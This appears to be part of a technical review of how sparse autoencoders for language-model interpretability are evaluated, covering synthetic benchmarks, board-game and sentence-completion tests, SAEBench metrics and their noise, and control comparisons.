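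Korznikov and colleagues divided the latents into fractions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they applied these in order, the smallest nested group contained half of the dictionary, which left room for both the roots and most of their common descendants, so it gave little protection against absorption. This could explain why Matryoshka lost its advantage over BatchTopK, but not why TopK did so much better than both.

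TopK's lead over BatchTopK remains the largest unexplained result. Both teams have published code, so researchers could test this directly by training TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka on SynthSAEBench with the same data, at an L0 near 34, once with 4,096 latents and once with 16,384. Comparing MCC, F1 and the number of dead latents across these runs would show whether width or training accounts for the conflict between the two teams' results.

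### Evidence from other tests

Other studies do not support a general advantage for TopK. In Wang and colleagues' test with 100 known features, plain TopK recovered them poorly, even though the data was far less crowded than Korznikov and colleagues' data. Wang and colleagues trained on only 100,000 samples, so the amount of training may matter more than the choice of TopK.

Matryoshka's advantage has appeared mainly where one feature implies another, as in SynthSAEBench and the small tree of features that Bussmann and colleagues tested. Researchers who expect such a hierarchy have good reason to try it, but should compare several sizes for the smallest group.

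BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly in both studies. The main exception was Korznikov and colleagues' run on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, where JumpReLU had an MMCS of 0.44 and BatchTopK had 0.32. At an L0 of 100, the difference almost disappeared.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee good recovery in either study, though designs that reconstruct better can also recover more. In Korznikov and colleagues' SynthSAEBench run at an L0 of 20, the four designs ranked the same on explained variance as on MMCS. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study, the best design for recovery reconstructed poorly. A researcher therefore cannot predict from reconstruction which design will recover more features, even on the same benchmark.

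Some of the largest gains have come more from changing how the autoencoder learns or encodes its inputs than from changing its activation function. The main examples are Wang and colleagues' fixed training order and BeFOND's learning rule.

The post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how SynthSAEBench's developers asked the AI model Claude to improve autoencoders on the benchmark. Claude found a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, turned it into an encoder and combined it with Matryoshka groups, which improved performance by a few percentage points. The developers had not yet verified that the changes help on language models. Repeatedly adjusting a design to raise its score on one synthetic dataset can also overfit it to that dataset, so the gain needs testing on data with other firing rates and correlations.

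For a new layer, BatchTopK or JumpReLU is a reasonable baseline, with Matryoshka as the main alternative if the concepts of interest form hierarchies. Plain TopK is also worth comparing because it is simple to train and its best result is much better than the others'. All candidates should have the same width and L0 and enough training to converge, since differences in these settings may explain why the two studies' results differ.

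## Judging a dictionary trained on a language model

The recovery scores used so far need a list of true features, which nobody has for a language model. For a few narrow tasks, researchers know some of what the activations must contain and can check whether a dictionary captures it. For ordinary text, they rely on proxy metrics, which test a dictionary on tasks that a good one should do well.

### Board games

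In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues studied two small transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The models saw only lists of moves, but linear classifiers can read the position of almost every piece from their activations. We might therefore expect a dictionary to capture properties such as "there is a knight on f3". There are 768 such properties for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello.

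The team scored dictionaries in two ways. Coverage finds the single latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Board reconstruction uses many latents at once. It takes 1,000 games and finds the latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that a property holds whenever one of its latents fires, and calculates the F1 of the predicted board. The best results were:

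| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction if several latents share a property. Suppose five latents each fire only on a different fifth of the boards with a knight on f3. Each has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 is only 0.33, even though together the latents identify every such board. As with the Arabic latents described earlier, we can't tell from low coverage whether the autoencoder split one feature or the model has several.

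Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and how well their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions, but the board scores showed that the larger ones captured more of the board.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applied these scores to eight designs on the Othello model, each with 8,192 latents. The team chose versions with an L0 between 184 and 260, but board reconstruction still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Architecture may not explain the whole range, because five of the autoencoders came from the 2024 study and the team trained the other three on differently scaled activations.

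Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from the distance between activations at consecutive moves. With the original activations, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time. With the latents of a Gated autoencoder, this rose to about 75%. A dictionary can therefore be useful for a task that nobody considered when training it, although the two groups' scores still overlapped a lot.

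Labelled properties can also help researchers choose settings. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a model that imitates chess players of different skill levels. It selects autoencoders by how well their best latents detect 93 chess concepts. The selected dictionaries had an expansion factor of 16, the largest in the search, so wider ones might have scored higher. Later experiments used a separate set of concepts, which keeps the selection from inflating their results.

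### A sentence-completion task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, also 2024) used a task that GPT-2 small can do and that researchers had already analysed in detail. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

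The team built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Mary appears once" is the average activation over all sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

x ≈ overall average + single-name direction + repeated-name direction + order direction

To make the model treat "Anna" as the single name, a researcher subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's. More than 80% of the time, such edits led to the same prediction as substituting the activations from a real "Anna" sentence. Researchers can judge autoencoders against this dictionary, even if it is not the only correct description of the activations.

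Makelov and colleagues compared L1 autoencoders with this standard by checking whether the reconstructions preserved the model's performance, how many latents they had to change to edit an attribute, and whether the latents matched simple combinations of the attributes. With autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, they could change the order attribute, and to a small extent the single name, by editing two to six latents. With autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, they often had to edit 32 or more. Both kinds had many interpretable latents, so interpretability did not guarantee control. The team did not tune the autoencoders thoroughly, and newer designs might do better.

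The comparison also showed that autoencoders can miss a feature that affects the model's answer because another feature is slightly stronger. In one attention head, the single and repeated names affect the answer by about the same amount, but the directions for the single names are slightly longer. Across many widths and penalty strengths, autoencoders learned latents for the single names but few for the repeated ones. When the team shrank the single-name directions in the activations, the autoencoders learned latents for more of the repeated names. Checking the dictionary against a list of expected concepts would reveal this gap, which reading the latents alone would not.

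### Proxy metrics for ordinary text

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight metrics for language-model autoencoders and applied them to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. Researchers often use five of these metrics, in addition to reconstruction and absorption, to compare designs.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents capture a labelled concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, it averages each latent's activation over each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a classifier on those latents alone and reports the classifier's accuracy on new texts. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 tasks and tunes each classifier more carefully.

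**Automated interpretation** tests whether latents can be described briefly. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description. A second model then sees 14 new texts, 4 chosen because the latent fires on them and 10 chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents. Most latents don't fire on random text, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, only 0.13 below a score of 0.84.

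**RAVEL** tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, it encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the result back into the model. If the edit targets the country, the model should output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The overall disentanglement score is their average. An edit that had no effect would score 0.5, and a supervised method reached 0.87.

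**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier. Suppose every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on data without this correlation:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

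If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.32.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the N latents most relevant to one class and calculates

TPP = drop in that class's accuracy − average drop for the other classes

If removing the "accountant" latents lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and the other classifiers' by 0.03, the score for that class is 0.17. The final score is the average over the classes.

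In Karvonen and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the eight metrics when L0 was between 40 and 200, although they reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK. At higher L0 they often lost this lead, and L1 autoencoders had the best single-latent probing scores. The best-scoring architecture can therefore change with the L0 used for the comparison.

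### Noise in the scores

Two of the metrics that Matryoshka led on were SCR and TPP, which did badly when Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited the benchmark in 2026. The audit began by evaluating one public Gemma autoencoder with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. In the table, noise is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean:

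| Metric | Mean score | Noise | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

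The last column shows how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be before evaluation noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Five evaluations give only a rough estimate of s, so the 95% threshold uses a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

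For TPP with 50 latents removed, the threshold is almost as large as the score itself.

For example, in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of training-data sizes, one autoencoder scored 0.797 on SAEBench's single-latent sparse probing after 50 million activation vectors and 0.805 after 500 million. The difference of 0.008 is well below the threshold of 0.035, so it isn't evidence that the extra data helped. The score after 5 million vectors was 0.756, which is 0.049 below the score after 500 million, so that difference is probably real.

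A difference in score can exceed the threshold without reflecting a difference in quality. The RAVEL score was 0.657 after training on 5 million vectors and 0.641 after 500 million, a difference of four times the threshold in favour of the dictionary with a hundredth of the data. The threshold covers only noise in the evaluation, and another training run might have reversed the order. The dictionary with less data also had a higher L0 (about 1,400 compared with 1,290), and Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0.

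The thresholds are also specific to the autoencoder that Chanin tested, since the standard deviations varied by up to about a factor of two among four public autoencoders. For the noisier metrics, it helps to average several evaluations, which lowers the threshold. The audit's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s with three evaluations of each dictionary and about 1.5s with five. The audit's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not match the formula. For single-latent sparse probing, three evaluations lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.020.

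### Whether the scores track recovery

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench and applied them to the 35 autoencoders described in the previous section. The test left out automated interpretation and RAVEL, which need a real language model.

Sparse probing did best, with a rank correlation with MCC between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that depended at least partly on the 4,096 most common features. Its correlation with latent F1 was weaker, and negative in one case. The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak false firings that would lower F1. The test also becomes too easy with 16 latents, where accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, although their MCC varied widely.

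With 10 latents removed, the perfect reference dictionary described earlier scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. SCR worked comparatively well at this setting, where its correlation with MCC was 0.65. With 500 removed, the correlation was −0.64. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary uses only one latent for a feature, so removing many latents also destroys unrelated information. A dictionary that spreads the feature over many latents would lose less.

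TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC when 10 latents were removed. It correlated more strongly with MCC on features too rare for the dictionary to represent, where a good metric should show no correlation. On Gemma-2-2b, TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell during training for all four autoencoders tested. Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP. Without them, the evidence for Matryoshka in SAEBench comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

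Even the better metrics can miss serious faults. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma autoencoder, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but wrote the wrong direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation hardly changed, because these tests use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Evidence about directions therefore has to come from a test that uses the decoder.

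### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Researchers usually compare small changes to one design, which is harder than comparing very different designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Training each variant three times, from different random seeds, made it possible to separate the effect of the variant from differences between runs and between checkpoints of the same run.

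The variant explained more than 20% of the variation in scores on only seven of 34 metrics, counting each setting separately. Noise alone would produce a share that large less than once in 1,000 cases. Four of the seven were basic measures: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity of the reconstruction with the input, and the share of live latents. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement, for which the variant explained only about a quarter of the variation.

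The best variant also depended on the metric. In all three runs, the variant with one sampled group scored best on the four basic measures, while the one with two scored best on sae-probes with five latents. Across the more informative metrics, the rank correlation between two metrics' orderings averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of four very different autoencoders. Without known features, nobody can tell which ordering was right. A researcher who compares variants using one metric and one training run of each may well be choosing at random.

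### An evaluation procedure

The metrics are more useful for rejecting bad dictionaries than for ranking good ones:

| Check | What a poor score suggests | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, effect on the model's predictions, dead latents | Training failed or stopped too early | Whether the latents match true features |
| sae-probes with 1 and 5 latents | The labelled concepts are missing or spread over many latents | Whether the decoder directions are right and whether latents fire too often |
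| RAVEL disentanglement | Changing latents does not alter one attribute cleanly | Whether this holds beyond the cities and Nobel laureates in the test |
| Automated interpretation | Many latents have no short description | Whether the model uses the concepts described |
| Absorption rate | General latents fail on specific cases | Whether other hierarchies have the same problem |

No combination of good scores proves recovery, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen autoencoders came close to trained ones on several of these tests.

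To choose between two designs for a given layer, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Train both designs at the same width and on the same data, at several L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the range from 20 to 200. Test higher values too if the results are still improving at 200.
2. Discard any autoencoder that fails the basic checks in the first row of the table, but do not use small differences in reconstruction to rank the rest.
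3. Pick a promising L0 for each design and train each at least three times from different starting weights. If the designs were equally good, all three runs of one would still beat all three runs of the other one time in ten. With four runs each, this falls to one in 35.
4. Evaluate every run with sae-probes and, for Gemma-2-2b, with RAVEL. One evaluation per run is usually enough, because these scores have little evaluation noise. SAEBench's version of RAVEL does not support other models, for which a researcher would need to write a similar editing test.
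5. Test the dictionaries on labelled concepts from the intended application. Use one set of concepts to choose the dictionary and another to report how well it works.
6. Prefer a design only if its average lead is larger than the minimum reliable difference and all its runs beat all the other design's runs. Otherwise, treat the two as tied and choose the one that is simpler or cheaper to train.

If different designs score best on sae-probes and RAVEL, the choice should depend on the intended use. Detecting a concept in new text depends mainly on when latents fire, which sae-probes tests. Changing the model's behaviour also depends on the decoder directions, so RAVEL is more relevant for that use.

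## Controls that a trained autoencoder should beat

A good score on a proxy metric means little until we know what score is possible without a good dictionary. Controls supply that comparison. Each one replaces part of the set-up and repeats the evaluation:

| Control | What changes | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Part of the autoencoder stays at or near random values | The score does not depend on learning that part |
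| Random transformer | The language model gets random weights | The score does not depend on anything the model learned |
| Supervised probe | A classifier trained on labels replaces the autoencoder | The autoencoder adds nothing for detecting that concept |
| Neurons | The layer's own units replace the latents | The layer did not need a learned dictionary |

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

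Korznikov and colleagues tested three ways of restricting what an autoencoder can learn. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, so training changes only the encoder and the biases. A frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

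The table shows their results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column is the RAVEL disentanglement score, which would be 0.5 for an edit with no effect.

| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
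| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones, so good scores on the usual metrics do not guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, their headline comparison uses whichever restricted variant scored best on each metric, and no single variant came close to the trained autoencoder on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing but did much worse on probing with five latents, while the frozen decoder did fairly well on probing and badly on editing.

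They also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons, covering five frozen versions, two architectures and three layers. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each design had only three seeds, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two designs are equal.

Six of the ten non-significant editing results are the comparisons with the soft-frozen decoder. The other four all come from JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 19 of Gemma, where even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so a control had almost no room to score lower. Where editing worked at all, the fully frozen variants were clearly worse than the fully trained autoencoder.

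The main conclusion therefore rests on the soft-frozen decoder, which is not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose u. If u points along a true feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. By a rough calculation, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

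Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen decoder therefore almost certainly has no latent with a similarity of 0.8 to that feature, but its latents may still have learned something about it. Several latents can share the same learned part. If their random parts are unrelated, those parts partly cancel, and seven such latents could together reconstruct about 80% of a feature's squared strength.

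Their own test of stricter limits supports this reading:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Size of the free part | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

The scores fall slowly as the free part shrinks, then drop sharply when it disappears, so even a small learned part seems to account for most of the score. A tie with the soft-frozen decoder is therefore evidence that RAVEL cannot distinguish accurate directions from rough ones. That is a real weakness in the metric, but it doesn't imply that random directions are good enough.

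Probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, so a frozen decoder is a weak control for them. The soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, but its encoder was still trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Single-latent probing is more worrying, because a frozen encoder still reached 0.638. Among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will correlate with almost any label.

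In tests of a new design, the frozen encoder is the more useful control for probing and interpretability scores, and the frozen decoder is more useful for editing. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three variants on the same data as the new design and measuring the gap on each metric separately.

### Randomising the language model

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on such models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings,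 the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens really activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random transformers overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a further control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

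That last result suggests an explanation. A random transformer still receives consistent information about which token it is reading, and its layers may preserve it. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dc. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)c

Only the directions change, so the coefficients c are just as sparse. An autoencoder could therefore correctly find a latent for the word "serendipitous" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a nonlinearity can make their inputs look sparser.

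Entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, which helps show what kind of latents an autoencoder has found. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so most of their latents responded to one or a few particular tokens. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe accurately, and so scores well.

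Other tests do separate trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in interpretability scores for one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues found a difference in their smallest models. The chess scores in the previous section were far higher for a trained model than for a random one. Heap and colleagues respond that board games are very different from language, where rare words make the data sparse in a way that already fits human concepts.

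A simpler explanation may be that a model has to compute a knight's position from many earlier moves, while a word's identity is present in the input. If so, the control is most useful for concepts that depend on context. If a dictionary detects sarcasm equally well in a trained and a random transformer, it is probably detecting individual words. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score does not show that autoencoders have succeeded on trained models, not that they fail on them.

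### Training a classifier on labels

A probe trained directly on the activations is the obvious alternative to an autoencoder for detecting a known concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B and the public Gemma Scope autoencoders. The autoencoder probes used sparse probing, described in the previous section, with 16 or 128 latents. The alternatives were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

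Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score would favour autoencoders unfairly. The team instead imagined a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data, and asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the test results. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

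The team found that autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They tested these conditions because an autoencoder might be expected to help more when data is poor, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has less chance to overfit. They also found no advantage when they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression with up to half the labels wrong.

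Autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent failed at the task, but it may still have recovered a true feature, since the model may have a separate feature for the English phrase.

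The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns both which tokens to attend to and what to look for in them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

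A comparison on Gemma-2-2B covered eight autoencoder architectures, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. The newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for probes trained to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They tested the probes on new datasets and jailbreaks. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe on a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probes on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

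The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information that no choice of latents could have recovered.

The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. The decision also drew on negative results from other groups and on known faults such as absorption. Two of the post's authors had also worked on the 113-dataset study. Smith and colleagues still planned to use autoencoders as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and had found them useful for spotting spurious patterns in their own datasets. They recommended that future work focus on autoencoders' faults rather than on better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

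In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments do not test whether an autoencoder has decomposed the activations correctly. Even a perfect autoencoder might not give better probes, because a probe limited to a few concepts would not necessarily generalise better than one that uses all the activations. Marks thought it would be fairer to have a person read the latents' descriptions and choose which latents the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small performance gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the autoencoder failed to find the right concept, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

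Marks's objection is right about recovery. A supervised probe can combine any number of true features to fit the label, while a single latent in a perfect dictionary represents only one. Losing to a probe is a good reason not to use an autoencoder to detect a concept that already has labels, but it is weak evidence that the autoencoder's latents are wrong. The loss of information in the reconstructions is stronger evidence of a fault, because a complete dictionary with a good encoder would have preserved that information.

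### Using the model's own neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputed that view of neurons in two 2026 publications. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, there was one neuron for all cars instead of several for particular kinds.

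Another well-known example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If superposition were the explanation, a later part of the network would have to recover the car feature from that combination of neurons. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019, now says that no later part does.

In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as one job. In Cammarata's account, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" can grow to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which a stricter reader might call two unrelated jobs.

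The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one that was far more important than the others.
- Given an automatically written description, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
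- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, counting only strong activations.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron fires only on French recipes, the description "French text" would separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly, even though it leaves out recipes. The evidence is also strongest for high activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

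testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that the results may depend on the texts used. Interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, so the post proposes repeating the tests on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The same objection applies to autoencoders, as the French "living room" example illustrates.

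Clean neurons would also be evidence against superposition only among the neurons themselves, not elsewhere in the network. Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several concepts. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for example if the features are at right angles to one another but not lined up with the neurons.

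The neurons in both publications are the hidden units of the model's feedforward layers. Each of these layers adds its output to the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers, and usually has several times as many neurons as that vector has dimensions. If every neuron stood for a different concept, their output directions could not all be at right angles, so the residual stream would hold the concepts in superposition. Many autoencoders, including those on Gemma and Pythia in the tests above, are trained on the residual stream, which has no natural units to use in place of the autoencoder's features.

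For an autoencoder trained on the hidden units of a feedforward layer, neurons are an important control that takes little compute. Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, latents were more interpretable than neurons on average. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which GPT-2 small's neurons separated geographic facts better than autoencoder latents did. Goodfire's percentages can't show which is better, because they come from different tests than autoencoder scores do. A fair comparison would run the same description and editing tests on latents and neurons from the same layer, with equal numbers active per input.

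### Checking that a matched latent fires

A latent's direction can match a feature almost perfectly even if the latent never activates on that feature. Bal tested for this in July 2026 with the toy network described earlier, which stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and presented inputs that contained only that feature. Bal then set the latent to zero and measured how much the feature's output fell compared with the other outputs. A second test switched the latent on artificially when the feature was absent.

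Bal compared a good TopK autoencoder (k = 4) with a deliberately poor one (k = 13). An average input contains fewer than two active features, so 13 is far too many. In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 closest latents never fired when their feature was present, which gives the paper's headline figure of 77%. According to the abstract, these features had passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 had, so the other 16 would have failed an ordinary recovery test anyway.

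A rerun with stricter control of randomness gives a better estimate:

| | Features with a similarity of at least 0.90 | Of these, latent never fires |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

All five failures occurred because the toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, d and −d, and the autoencoder had learned only one latent for each pair. That latent has an absolute similarity of almost 1 with both features, but a ReLU lets it fire for only one. Keeping the sign of the similarity would have revealed the problem without any intervention. MCC also ignores signs, but it matches each latent to at most one feature.

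The same five latents worked for editing. When Bal forced them to negative values, which their encoders never produce, the missing feature's output rose strongly, with little effect on the other features. So a latent can be useless for detecting a feature but still give the right direction for changing it.

These rates come from one training run of each autoencoder on a tiny network, with features presented one at a time. Bal also tried the method on a published GPT-2 small autoencoder, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

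The firing check is still worth copying because it needs only labelled examples and one pass through the encoder. Like latent F1, it measures recall, but it starts from each concept instead of each latent, so it also finds concepts that no latent responds to. If a latent passes, setting it to zero and measuring the change in the model's output shows whether the model uses what the latent detects.
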